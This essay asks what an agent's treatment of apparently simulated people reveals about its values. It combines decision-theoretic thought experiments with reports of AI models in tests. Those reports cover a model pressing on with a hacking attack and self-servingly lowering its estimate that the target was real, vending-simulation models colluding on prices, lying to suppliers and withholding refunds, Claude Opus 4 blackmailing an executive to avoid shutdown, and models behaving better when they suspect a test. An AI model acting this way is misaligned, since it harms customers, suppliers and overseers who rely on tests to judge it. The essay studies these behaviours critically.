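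Anthropic's replays suggest that a warning has much more effect before the attack than during it. When the attack was about to begin, Mythos 5 went ahead in 83% of replays. Infobae reports that this fell to 13% when researchers first edited the model's notes to warn that it might harm real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in only 5% when given explicit proof that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic calls this effect momentum, meaning that the model treated the plan as already sound because of its own progress notes.

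If a person had the same weakness, Rosen would be right to look for blame at an earlier point. By the time the maintainer said no, nothing was likely to change the agent's mind. It makes more sense to blame the agent for what it did at the beginning, when a warning would still have worked and it had not yet given itself a reason to ignore one.

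## What does an agent's treatment of apparent people reveal about its values?

Someone who harms a real person and says "I thought nobody was there" is blaming a false belief rather than callousness. This claim is hard to check from the act alone, because an agent's actions depend on both its beliefs and its values, and very different combinations of the two can lead to the same act.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives an example from poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely. But he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and expect to win because the odds favor her. Or she may want Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win big, taking his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. Her call fits both explanations,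 even though they give her opposite goals and opposite expectations about who will win.

We could learn more by watching Alice play a hand in which she knows what Bob has. If she called only when she was sure to win, we would conclude that she wanted the money. Similarly, we can learn more about how an agent values other people if we know whether it thought they were real.

### Kind and competent, or cruel and hopeless?

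Even then, we are assuming that Alice is reasonably good at getting what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what we could infer without that assumption. They divide an agent into a reward function, which specifies how much it values each possible action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases. Even an observer who knew what the agent would do in every possible situation couldn't work out its reward function, because for any reward function there is some planner that would produce the same behaviour.

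Suppose a woman puts her coat over a man who is asleep in the snow. Her behaviour fits all of these descriptions:

- She wants him to be warm, and she is good at getting what she wants.
- She wants him to freeze, but she always chooses the worst possible way to get what she wants.
- She wants nothing at all and simply behaves as she does.
- All she wants, at each moment, is to do whatever she does at that moment.

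We would normally dismiss the last three explanations as absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't do so on the grounds that the first is simpler. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Turning the kind, competent woman into the cruel, hopeless one means reversing both her values and the way she pursues them, which takes only two minus signs, so the programs are about equally long. The explanation on which she wants nothing is among the shortest available. Any program that specifies her values and how she pursues them also generates her behaviour, so a program can generate the behaviour in the same way and add "and she wants nothing" at hardly any extra length.

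They also argue, less formally, that the sensible explanation is longer than the empty ones because it has to specify which of her choices were mistakes and how bad they were. This argument is less convincing, because a sensible account of her mind could turn out to be the shortest way to generate her behaviour, just as the laws of physics may be the shortest way to generate the events they govern. Even then, the version with two minus signs would be almost as short.

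Observers therefore need assumptions about values or rationality that they can't derive from behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. People often agree about each other's motives, so they must already share some of these assumptions. But this agreement has limits, since Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

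With suitable assumptions, an observer can infer a good deal about an agent's values from its behavior. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote a program that assumes people plan to get what they want, with some random error, but can have false beliefs and give in to temptation. In one example, a woman takes a long route to a vegetarian café. She may be avoiding a doughnut shop on the shorter route because she knows she would stop there, or she may have set out for a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed. The program estimates how likely each explanation is. In another example, someone visits a doughnut shop twice and the café once. The program still assigns a 59% probability to their preferring the café, because temptation could explain the visits to the doughnut shop. A version that ignores temptation infers that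 they prefer doughnuts.

Human observers seem to reason in a similar way. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) describes an experiment in which people watched an agent solve a puzzle with locked doors and hidden keys. A model that inferred the agent's goals, beliefs and plans together matched people's judgments much better than models that left out the agent's mental states or plans.

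### Four agents and a coat

We can compare four agents, assuming each is fairly competent at pursuing what it values. Each comes across a man asleep in a doorway on a freezing night and would like his coat. If he is conscious, he will suffer badly without it.

- The caring agent gives weight to the interests of anyone who can be harmed.
- The uniformly kind agent treats everything that looks like a person well, whether or not it thinks the figure is conscious.
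- The performer cares about its reputation but not about the man.
- The indifferent agent cares about neither.

The table shows what each agent does, depending on whether it believes the man is real and whether it believes somebody is watching. Any watcher would mildly disapprove of taking a coat from anything that looks like a person.

| | Real, watched | Real, unwatched | Empty, watched | Empty, unwatched |
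|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Caring** | Leaves it | Leaves it | Takes it | Takes it |
| **Uniformly kind** | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| **Performer** | Leaves it | Takes it | Leaves it | Takes it |
| **Indifferent** | Takes it | Takes it | Takes it | Takes it |

The caring and indifferent agents behave identically whenever they believe the man is empty. Their behavior would differ if they believed he was real, but if an agent also believes somebody is watching, we could still mistake a performer for a caring agent. To find out whether an agent cares about the man, we need to see what it does when it believes that he is real and that nobody will know.

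### What one theft tells us

Real agents are less predictable than the table suggests, so an observer has to work with probabilities. Suppose you think a stranger is equally likely to be any of the four agents, and then learn that the stranger took the coat while believing nobody was watching. You can update each probability by multiplying it by the chance that an agent of that kind would have taken the coat, then dividing each result by the total of the results so that they add up to 100%. The chances in this table are invented.

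| | Chance of theft if it believes he is empty | Your probability after the theft | Chance of theft if it believes he is real | Your probability after the theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Caring** | 90% | 32% | 1% | 0.5% |
| **Uniformly kind** | 5% | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |
| **Performer** | 95% | 33% | 95% | 49.5% |
| **Indifferent** | 95% | 33% | 95% | 49.5% |

If the thief believed the man was empty, the theft almost rules out the uniformly kind agent but barely helps distinguish the caring agent from the indifferent one, because an indifferent agent was only about 1.06 times as likely as a caring one to take the coat. If the thief believed the man was real, an indifferent agent was 95 times as likely to take it. About 84 thefts from figures the agent thought were empty would provide as much evidence as one theft from a man it thought was real, assuming each theft is independent of the others.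 If a caring agent has already decided that empty figures don't need coats, further thefts from them add almost no evidence.

Usually you don't know what the thief believed. Suppose you think the thief is equally likely to be the caring agent or the indifferent one, and that there is an even chance the thief believed the man was real. The theft raises your probability that the thief is indifferent from 50% to 68%. It also lowers your probability that the thief believed the man was real from 50% to 34%, because an innocent mistake would explain why a caring agent took the coat. If you then find good evidence that the thief believed the man was empty, your probability of indifference falls to 51%. If you find good evidence that the thief believed he was real, it rises to 99%. In this example, evidence about the belief matters more than the theft.

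The numbers would be different for Conrad, who locked Mr Hale in a cellar to enjoy his pleading. We learn more about an agent's values from harm it seeks out than from harm it does for some other benefit. Many caring people might take a coat from an empty figure, but few would want to hear it beg. If 2% of caring agents and 20% of indifferent ones would do what Conrad did, then an indifferent agent is ten times as likely as a caring one to do it. His conduct is therefore evidence of indifference, even though he knows that Mr Hale feels nothing.

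### How little does the harm weigh?

An agent that is unsure whether its victim is real gives us a different kind of evidence. Suppose it harms a figure for a gain of B, when its credence that the figure is real is p. Let W be how much weight it gives to doing that harm to a real person, measured on the same scale as B. If the agent weighs expected costs against benefits, it will go ahead only if B is greater than p × W. So by going ahead, it shows that

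W < B / p

This uses the expected value rule in reverse, inferring from the agent's actions how bad it could have thought the harm was.

For example, suppose the coat is worth $60 to a thief who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the man is real. By taking it, he shows that he values keeping a real man from freezing at less than $300. If he thought the chance was one in a hundred, the limit would be $6,000. At one in a million it would be $60 million, and we would learn almost nothing about him from the theft, since even a very caring person might take the coat.

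If he leaves the coat for the man's sake, we can infer that W is at least B / p. Someone who takes it when p is 1% but leaves it when p is 10% therefore puts the harm between $600 and $6,000. An observer could narrow the range by offering the agent more such choices.

B is only what the thief gains compared with his best harmless alternative. If he could have bought an identical coat next door for $10, robbing the man saved him $10. At a credence of one in five, the limit then falls from $300 to $50. An agent that does grave harm to avoid a trivial inconvenience reveals much more about itself than one that does the same harm to survive.

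The inference fails if the agent doesn't weigh expected harm. Someone might care a great deal about real people but treat any chance below one in fifty as zero. He would take the coat at one in a hundred, and we would be wrong to conclude that he values the man's suffering at less than $6,000. Someone else might follow a strict rule against robbing anything with even a tiny chance of being real, and we would overestimate how much he cares if we assumed he was weighing the harm. Before relying on the limit, we should check whether the agent's choices change as p and B change.

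Another problem is that we can infer from the theft only that p × W is less than $60, not what p or W is separately. This holds both for a thief with a credence of 20% who puts the harm at $200 and for one with a credence of 1% who puts it at $4,000. Economists face the same difficulty when they try to infer both probabilities and values from people's choices.

An observer could try to measure p separately with a bet. Suppose the thief would pay at most $20 for a ticket that pays $100 if the man turns out to be real. This suggests that his credence is about one in five, but only if $100 would be worth as much to him whether or not the man is real. If he would be too ashamed of robbing a real man to enjoy the money, he will pay less for the ticket, and the observer will underestimate his credence.

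### What kindness shows

When an agent believes that the man is real and that somebody is watching, leaving the coat is weak evidence that it cares about him, because an agent that only pretended to care would leave it too. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) describes a simple model of this problem, in which an AI can comply with its evaluator's wishes, defect, or pretend. Pretending means serving its own goals as well as it can without any risk of detection. The evaluator can't distinguish this from complying, so an AI whose goals conflict with the evaluator's always does better by pretending and never has a reason to comply.

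Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a more general result about agents that can pick up signs that they are being tested. Good behaviour in a finite set of tests can't show which values such an agent has, only that it is one of the agents that behave well in those tests, some of which may behave badly elsewhere. An agent may do so without scheming, because it has learned good habits that depend on features of the tests.

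An agent's treatment of apparent people reveals more about its values if it believes it is unwatched, but some agents may never believe this. Bostrom suggested that people running a simulation might reward or punish its inhabitants. An agent that took this seriously could be generous to strangers for a whole lifetime without caring about any of them. The strangers would be treated well, but they would have reason to worry about what the agent would do if it stopped believing in the simulators.

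Leaving the coat is much better evidence of concern for the man if the agent believes that he is real and that nobody is watching. With the same invented numbers, the probability is about 48% that the agent is the caring type, about 48% that it is the uniformly kind type, and about 2% for each of the other two types.

An agent that leaves the coat when it is sure the man is empty has about an 83% probability of being uniformly kind. But we still wouldn't know how much it cares about those who can suffer. It may be following a habit, or it may dislike the thought of robbing anything with a face. To test this, we could give it one blanket and show it two shivering men, one of whom it knows to be empty. An agent that cares about suffering would give the blanket to the conscious man, while a uniformly kind agent might toss a coin, which could leave him without it.

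Sparrow argued that people almost never show real virtue in how they treat robots. This is more plausible when people are certain that the robot feels nothing. If someone thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that an apparent man is conscious, and still leaves a $60 coat for his sake, they value avoiding the harm to a real man at $60,000 or more. So kindness to a figure that probably isn't conscious can be strong evidence of concern for real people, provided the agent is kind because it might be.

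### Beliefs that suit the agent

An agent's wish to harm people may lead it to conclude that they are unreal. Suppose the thief has not yet noticed the coat when a passer-by asks him whether the man in the doorway is real. He says there is a 30% chance. Then he sees the coat, thinks it over, and lowers the chance to 1%, although he has learned nothing new about whether the man is real.

The limit on W is $6,000 if we use the credence he now claims to have, and $200 if we use his earlier one. The higher limit is too generous to him, because his wish for the coat helped to produce the low credence. The lower limit may be unfair, since he might not have taken the coat if he had still thought there was a 30% chance that the man was real. He could value preventing the man's suffering at $1,000 and still rob him after persuading himself that the man was almost certainly not real. If you had to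 sleep in a doorway near him, though, the lower limit would be the better guide, because his concern would not protect you if it disappeared whenever he saw something he wanted.

A self-serving belief can also be evidence that the agent has some concern for its victims. An indifferent agent doesn't need to convince itself that the man isn't conscious, because it would take the coat anyway. The thief seems to care enough to want an excuse, but not enough to give up the coat. He might also be preparing a story for other people, in which case he may be more honest about his doubts when he thinks nobody will find out what he said.

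Mythos 5 made a similar adjustment. Anthropic reports that when researchers asked why it was going ahead despite a 5% chance that its target was real, the model cut its estimate to 1–2% or less. It had received no new evidence about the target, but the lower estimate made the limit on W at least two and a half times as high.

People also make honest mistakes, so one convenient error doesn't prove that a belief is self-serving. We need to know whether the errors tend to serve the agent's interests. A careless but honest judge might mistake 20% of real people for empty figures, whatever they were wearing. If someone makes this mistake about 20% of people in rags and 60% of people in good coats, the coats are probably affecting his judgment. If we then offer him a reward for every real person he finds, and he decides that most of the people in good coats are real, this is further evidence that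 his beliefs depend on his interests.

But a belief can be convenient for someone who holds it for other reasons. A young scholar at Port-Royal might have accepted that animals are machines because teachers he admired told him so, before he thought of cutting one open. His belief would reveal less about his values than if he had adopted it to avoid feeling guilty.

An agent's willingness to check whether apparent people are real may help reveal its values. Suppose an honest man values the coat at $60, thinks there is a 20% chance that its owner is real, and puts the harm of robbing a real owner at $1,000. Without a test he should leave the coat, because the expected harm of taking it is $200. A test that could tell him for certain is worth $48 to him, because there is an 80% chance that it would let him take the coat without hurting anyone. If the thief values the coat and the harm the same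 way but really believes that the chance is 1%, the test is worth $9.40 to him, because it would remove an expected harm of $10 in exchange for a 1% chance of having to give up the coat. If the thief refuses a free, instant test, either he would have robbed a real man anyway or he doesn't want to know the answer.

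## How do AI models behave when they think the people affected are not real?

A caring agent and an indifferent one would both take a coat from a man they believed had no conscious experience, so we learn little about an agent's values by watching how it acts among figures it thinks are simulated. Yet developers do much of their testing of AI models with simulated people. A model may write to a customer or supplier who is really another program, and some models realise this. Models often write out their reasoning before they act, so we have a record, though not a fully reliable one, of what they thought they were doing.

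### A year of selling snacks

*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) tests whether language models can do a simple job, running a simulated vending machine business, for a long time without losing track of it. Every model had runs that went wrong, sometimes because it misread a delivery schedule or forgot its orders. Later models make much more money, and their methods have become as interesting as their earnings.

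Andon Labs describes the current version of its test in *Vending-Bench 2*. The model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to run a vending machine in San Francisco. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices, restocks the machine and handles refund requests. Some of the suppliers try to cheat it. Andon Labs tells the model that its main goal is to maximise profit and that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance". In some versions, the company has told it to do whatever it takes. In a competitive version called the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another, but Andon Labs scores each one separately.

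Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, set a record by finishing with about $8,000 on average. In the Arena it recruited all three rivals into a price-fixing cartel, and Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3. It falsely told one supplier that it was a loyal customer who bought exclusively from them, and got a 40% discount. According to Inc., it also offered a customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to pay it. In its review of the year, quoted in a summary by Claude World, the model listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies and said it had saved hundreds of dollars.

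Results for its successors were mixed. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported fewer cartels and lower profits. Claude Fable 5 reversed some of that improvement in June. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 was the only model to start any price-fixing in five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten.

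Claude Opus 5 went further in July, proposing or joining cartels in all six of its Arena runs. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Over the six runs, Opus 5 paid its customers $8.54 in refunds, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won.

GPT-5.6 Sol also behaved badly. Inc. Russia reports that it persuaded its rivals not to sell drinks below $2.15, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, so it matched Sol's price. Sol then complained that Opus 5 had broken the agreement to the simulated management, which never intervened in anything.

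### Simulated customers, simulated money

Fable 5 itself gave the most charitable explanation. According to AI Engineer's (2026) report of a talk by Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson, the model was considering whether to refund a customer for a defective item and reasoned that it could skip the payment because customers are "part of the simulation anyway". If sentientism is true and these customers are simple programs that feel nothing, the model was right that refusing the refund would not wrong them.

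But if the customer's $3.50 is simulated, so is the $3.50 that the model keeps. As with the two passers-by and the bus, the doubt applies to both sides and cancels out. A model that ignores the customer's loss because it is imaginary, but still counts the firm's gain, applies the doubt only where it is convenient.

The real gain available to the model is a better score, and both the score and the people who read it exist outside the simulation. Developers and businesses want to know whether a model would treat real customers decently, so they are in much the same position as the engineers watching Nadia's simulated town. If Fable 5 cared about the customers it might serve later, it would have a reason to treat the simulated ones as it would treat real ones, because otherwise the people who decide whether to give it a shop may misjudge how it would treat real customers.

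One could reply that the researchers asked for the highest balance, so a model that wants to help them should get the highest balance it can. This is reasonable if the model thinks they only want to measure its commercial ability. But the justification then depends on the model's view of what the test is for, not on whether the customers are real.

Fable 5 also doesn't apply its excuse consistently. It refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it, although a simulated insurer feels no more than a simulated customer. It ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered offering a rival a price-fixing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". If it simply thought nobody could be hurt, it would not need a more respectable name for the agreement.

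### What the model can get away with

Andon Labs suggests, while calling the idea speculative, that Fable 5's limits depend on how easily misconduct can be detected, not on how much real-world harm it would do. Informal collusion and small lies in a negotiation are harder to spot than outright fraud. The model's own mention of "plausible deniability" fits this reading. TechRepublic reports a remark by Opus 5 in one run that also fits, that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens (the units of text a model processes) because there was no clear penalty. The remark gave no weight to whether the customers were real.

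The evidence is still limited. Insurance fraud differs from collusion in more than ease of detection. Most people know that insurance fraud is a crime, whereas a model can justify an agreement about prices as sensible business, as Fable 5 did. Fable 5 also wrote down its hopes of deniability where the researchers could read them, so if it was trying to avoid detection, it seems to have been thinking only of the simulated authorities.

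Training could also produce the same pattern without the model calculating its chances of being caught. Developers can correct only the misconduct they notice. If they notice fraud more often than false quotes, their models will avoid fraud but still invent quotes.

Claude Opus 5.5 was similarly scrupulous about some things and not others. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but continued to refuse refunds and lie to suppliers. In one email, it multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that an earlier distributor had charged it roughly the reduced amounts. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up, so these were not slips of memory.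 Earlier models' cartels had drawn a lot of attention by then. It is unclear whether Anthropic trained specifically against cartels, but the result is what we would expect if it had.

Researchers could test the idea properly by telling the model that an auditor will compare its quotes with its invoices. If it then stops inventing quotes but still ignores refund requests, which nobody is auditing, its behavior depends more on the risk of detection than on who gets hurt.

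### Playing to win

Perhaps the model is only playing a game. We don't think a poker player is dishonest because she bluffs, or that someone who betrays an ally in the board game Diplomacy wrongs the people of the ally's country. The only goal in the instructions is the bank balance, and Andon Labs gives the model rivals that are trying to beat it.

Some models had the same goal and behaved much better. GPT-6 Astra has the highest average on Vending-Bench 2, about $15,500, and Andon Labs says it never lied. GPT-5.6 Sol paid 77 times as much in refunds as Opus 5 and still beat it. So the instruction doesn't force a model to cheat customers, and cheating them isn't a particularly good way to win. The instruction may still be part of the explanation, since a model with a weak commitment to honesty might need only a small push.

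The comparison with poker is also imperfect, because poker players agree to be bluffed when they sit down, while a supplier has not agreed to hear invented quotes. Real employers also say "make as much money as you can", so a model that treats any instruction to maximise something as an invitation to play a game will often mistake real work for a game.

In the Inc. Russia article, Petersson accepts that the models knew they were in a simulation. But he says that people generally understand the difference between a game and real life, and nobody has yet shown that current models do. This seems right, particularly after the hacking incidents of 2026. Someone can be ruthless at Diplomacy and still be kind at home, but only if they know when the game has ended.

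*How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can't Get?* (2026) describes an October 2026 test with a more realistic setting. Vals AI asked six assistants to recover £350 for a train ticket after the deadline for claims had passed, in a user request that included the words "I don't care what it takes". The assistants could read the live web and the user's email, and they wrote to real organisations such as the train company, but Vals AI intercepted every message and had simulated recipients answer.

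Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days, 50 of them to the office of one member of parliament. Fable 5.1 told five organisations that the user's mother was ill and falsely blamed her illness for the late claim. TechRadar's *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund* adds that Opus 5.5 sent only eight messages in twelve simulated weeks, and that Gemini 3.8 Flash recognised the test after an error in a web form.

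If the other assistants believed the recipients were real, a model can lie or pester people for its user even when it thinks they exist. Opus 5.5's restraint would also fit a model that is more considerate when it believes its messages reach somebody. But Vals AI ran each model only once, on one task, so either pattern could be due to chance.

### Blackmail and the belief that it is a test

In the vending simulation, thinking that people are unreal seems to make at least one model more willing to mistreat them. An earlier experiment by Anthropic suggests the opposite. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) had Claude Opus 4 manage email at a fictional company. The messages showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. The model could threaten to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

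In one version, the researchers asked the model to first consider whether it was in a test or a real deployment. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of the runs where it said it was in a test.

The researchers sorted the runs afterwards by what Opus 4 had said about whether the situation was real, rather than assigning it a belief at random. The results therefore don't establish the obvious and alarming interpretation, that Opus 4 behaves well when it thinks it is being tested and badly when it thinks the situation is real. Perhaps it tends to call the situation real when it is already inclined towards blackmail, since threatening a fictional executive makes no sense.

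If the model called half of 1,000 runs real, the two rates would imply about 308 cases of blackmail. The model would have called the situation real in about 89% of those cases and about 32% of the other runs. We would get the same numbers if the model first leaned towards or away from blackmail and then formed its opinion about reality to match. In either case, it might not have believed what it said.

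Researchers can avoid this problem by changing the model's belief themselves. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenAI models that sometimes hid information or secretly broke rules, and found causal evidence that being aware of a test reduces this behaviour and being unaware of it increases it. For its September 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic suppressed patterns of activity inside the model that were associated with recognising tests, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often. So sorting probably does not explain all of the difference in Opus 4, although we cannot tell from either result how large the true effect on blackmail was.

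Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in scenarios like this one, but it often remarked that it was being tested, so this is weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. However, in Anthropic's replays of the 2026 hacking incidents, making the internet look more real changed what Mythos 5 said about its target far more than what it did.

Believing that a situation is a test can make one model behave better and another worse, depending on what the test seems to measure. A model with this belief concludes that nobody in the scene can be hurt and that somebody outside it is watching. An email about an executive's affair looks like a test of ethics, so a model trying to pass will not use the affair against him. Running a vending machine with a bank balance looks like a test of business skill, so a model trying to pass has a reason to withhold refunds, which lower the balance. The performer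 from the coat example, who cares only about its reputation, would behave well in the first case and cheat in the second. A caring agent might do the same if it thought that no real person would suffer in either.

### Telling the model who is on the other end

The cleanest experiment would change only the description of the other party, as Karpus and colleagues did with human players. One could send a model the same refund request from "a customer", "an AI agent acting for a customer" and "a simulated customer", and count how often it grants the refund.

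Some experiments vary what models are told about the others involved, but most of them study strategy, not concern for others. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, had 28 models play a game in which each player tries to guess two thirds of the average guess. Players should guess lower the more cleverly they expect the others to reason. Kim told the models that they were playing against humans, other AI models, or AI models like themselves. Three quarters of the models changed their guesses depending on the opponent, generally guessing lower against AIs. This shows that a label can change what a model does, but not that the model cares less about one kind of opponent, because the winning guess depends on how the opponents think.

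In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had models play a game in which each player decides how much to put into a common pot. They described the other player as either another AI agent or a copy of the model itself, and this description significantly affected how much the models cooperated. A model might put in more because it predicts that a copy will match its contribution.

The Trust game would avoid this problem. If a model plays second and shares less with a partner it believes to be simulated, even after the partner has trusted it, its expectations about what the partner will do can't be the reason.

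Describing a customer as "simulated" causes a problem that "human" and "AI" don't, because it implies that the customer may feel nothing and also reveals that the scenario is a test. To separate the two effects, the researchers could describe a real sale in which the customer is a person but everyone else in the queue is a training program, and ask the model how to divide a limited stock of refunds among them. A model that cares about people would serve the person first.

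Vending-Bench wasn't built to answer this question. Inc. Russia says that the Arena models in July knew their rivals were AIs with human pseudonyms, while their customers and suppliers were part of the simulated environment. The models had different reasons to deceive each group, so we can't tell from the emails how much the descriptions of those groups mattered. A slide from Petersson's talk, reproduced by AI Engineer (2026), proposes making the simulation more realistic or putting the models in the real world. Andon Labs has tried the second approach with a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, where the models interview real job applicants who need the money.

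### What Claude's constitution says

Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes how the company wants its models to think and behave. The January 2026 version discusses long tasks in which Claude meets an obstacle, such as a failed test or a refused permission. It warns Claude against motivated reasoning that would let it finish the task. It asks Claude "to be especially careful in concluding that a situation is unreal", to consider what would be at stake if the situation were real, and to err on the side of caution. If Claude can't do the task properly, it may say so.

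This guidance addresses both the credence p and the harm H in the expected value rule. Claude should distrust a low p that suits it, and should work out H before deciding that p is low enough to ignore. The constitution also asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing or observing it.

Claude can follow this guidance without believing that every situation is real. A model could write "this is probably a simulation" and still pay the refund. The guidance is about how a model acts on that thought, so the model can still be honest about the evidence.

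The guidance describes Mythos 5's later mistake so well that the model's conduct is discouraging. Either training did not make the guidance influence the model strongly enough, or the model thought it was being careful. The second possibility is harder to fix with more guidance, because an agent that has talked itself into something usually believes it has thought the matter through.

### Real by default

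A simpler policy is to treat apparent people as real unless there is very good evidence that they aren't. Suppose an assistant deals with 1,000 apparent people, of whom 990 are simulated. Treating a simulated person as real wastes 5 units of effort, and treating a real person as simulated does 1,000 units of harm. Treating everybody as real therefore wastes 4,950 units, while treating everybody as simulated does 10,000 units of harm. Treating everybody as real is better even though it is mistaken 99% of the time. It would be worse if each mistake wasted 20 units, because the total waste would be 19,800.

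An agent that could trust its own credences wouldn't need a default, because it could apply the expected value rule case by case. A default helps because it is harder for an agent to argue itself out of. Mythos 5 lowered its estimate when challenged. Under a default, a model that did this would gain nothing by it until it found actual evidence.

Applying the policy to everything that looks like a person would ruin fiction, but it can depend on what an action would do if the person were real. A model can write a murder scene for a novelist because the words of a story can't reach the victim, even if he exists. It should be more careful about sending an email, which would reach whoever is at the other end.

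Games are less of a problem than they seem, because you can treat an opponent as real and still deceive her. A real poker player has agreed to be bluffed. Similarly, the constitution applies its honesty norms to sincere assertions and leaves room for role-play that a user has set up. By that standard, a model may lie to another character in a murder mystery. It may lie to a simulated wholesaler only if someone has set up a game in which lying is part of the fun, and Andon Labs doesn't say in its instructions that anyone has.

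Testing suffers most when models treat simulations as real. Security researchers need models to break into practice systems, and a model that treats each one as a real hospital's system will be useless to them. But it isn't safe for models to simply believe researchers who say a system is simulated, since the false statement that Claude was in a simulation helped cause the incidents of 2026. A sensible compromise is for models to require better evidence as the possible harm grows. The tester's word may be enough for a model to insult a simulated customer. Before a model attacks a computer, it should have a list of the addresses it may touch, and it should stop when it reaches one that isn't on the list, even if it thinks that address is simulated.
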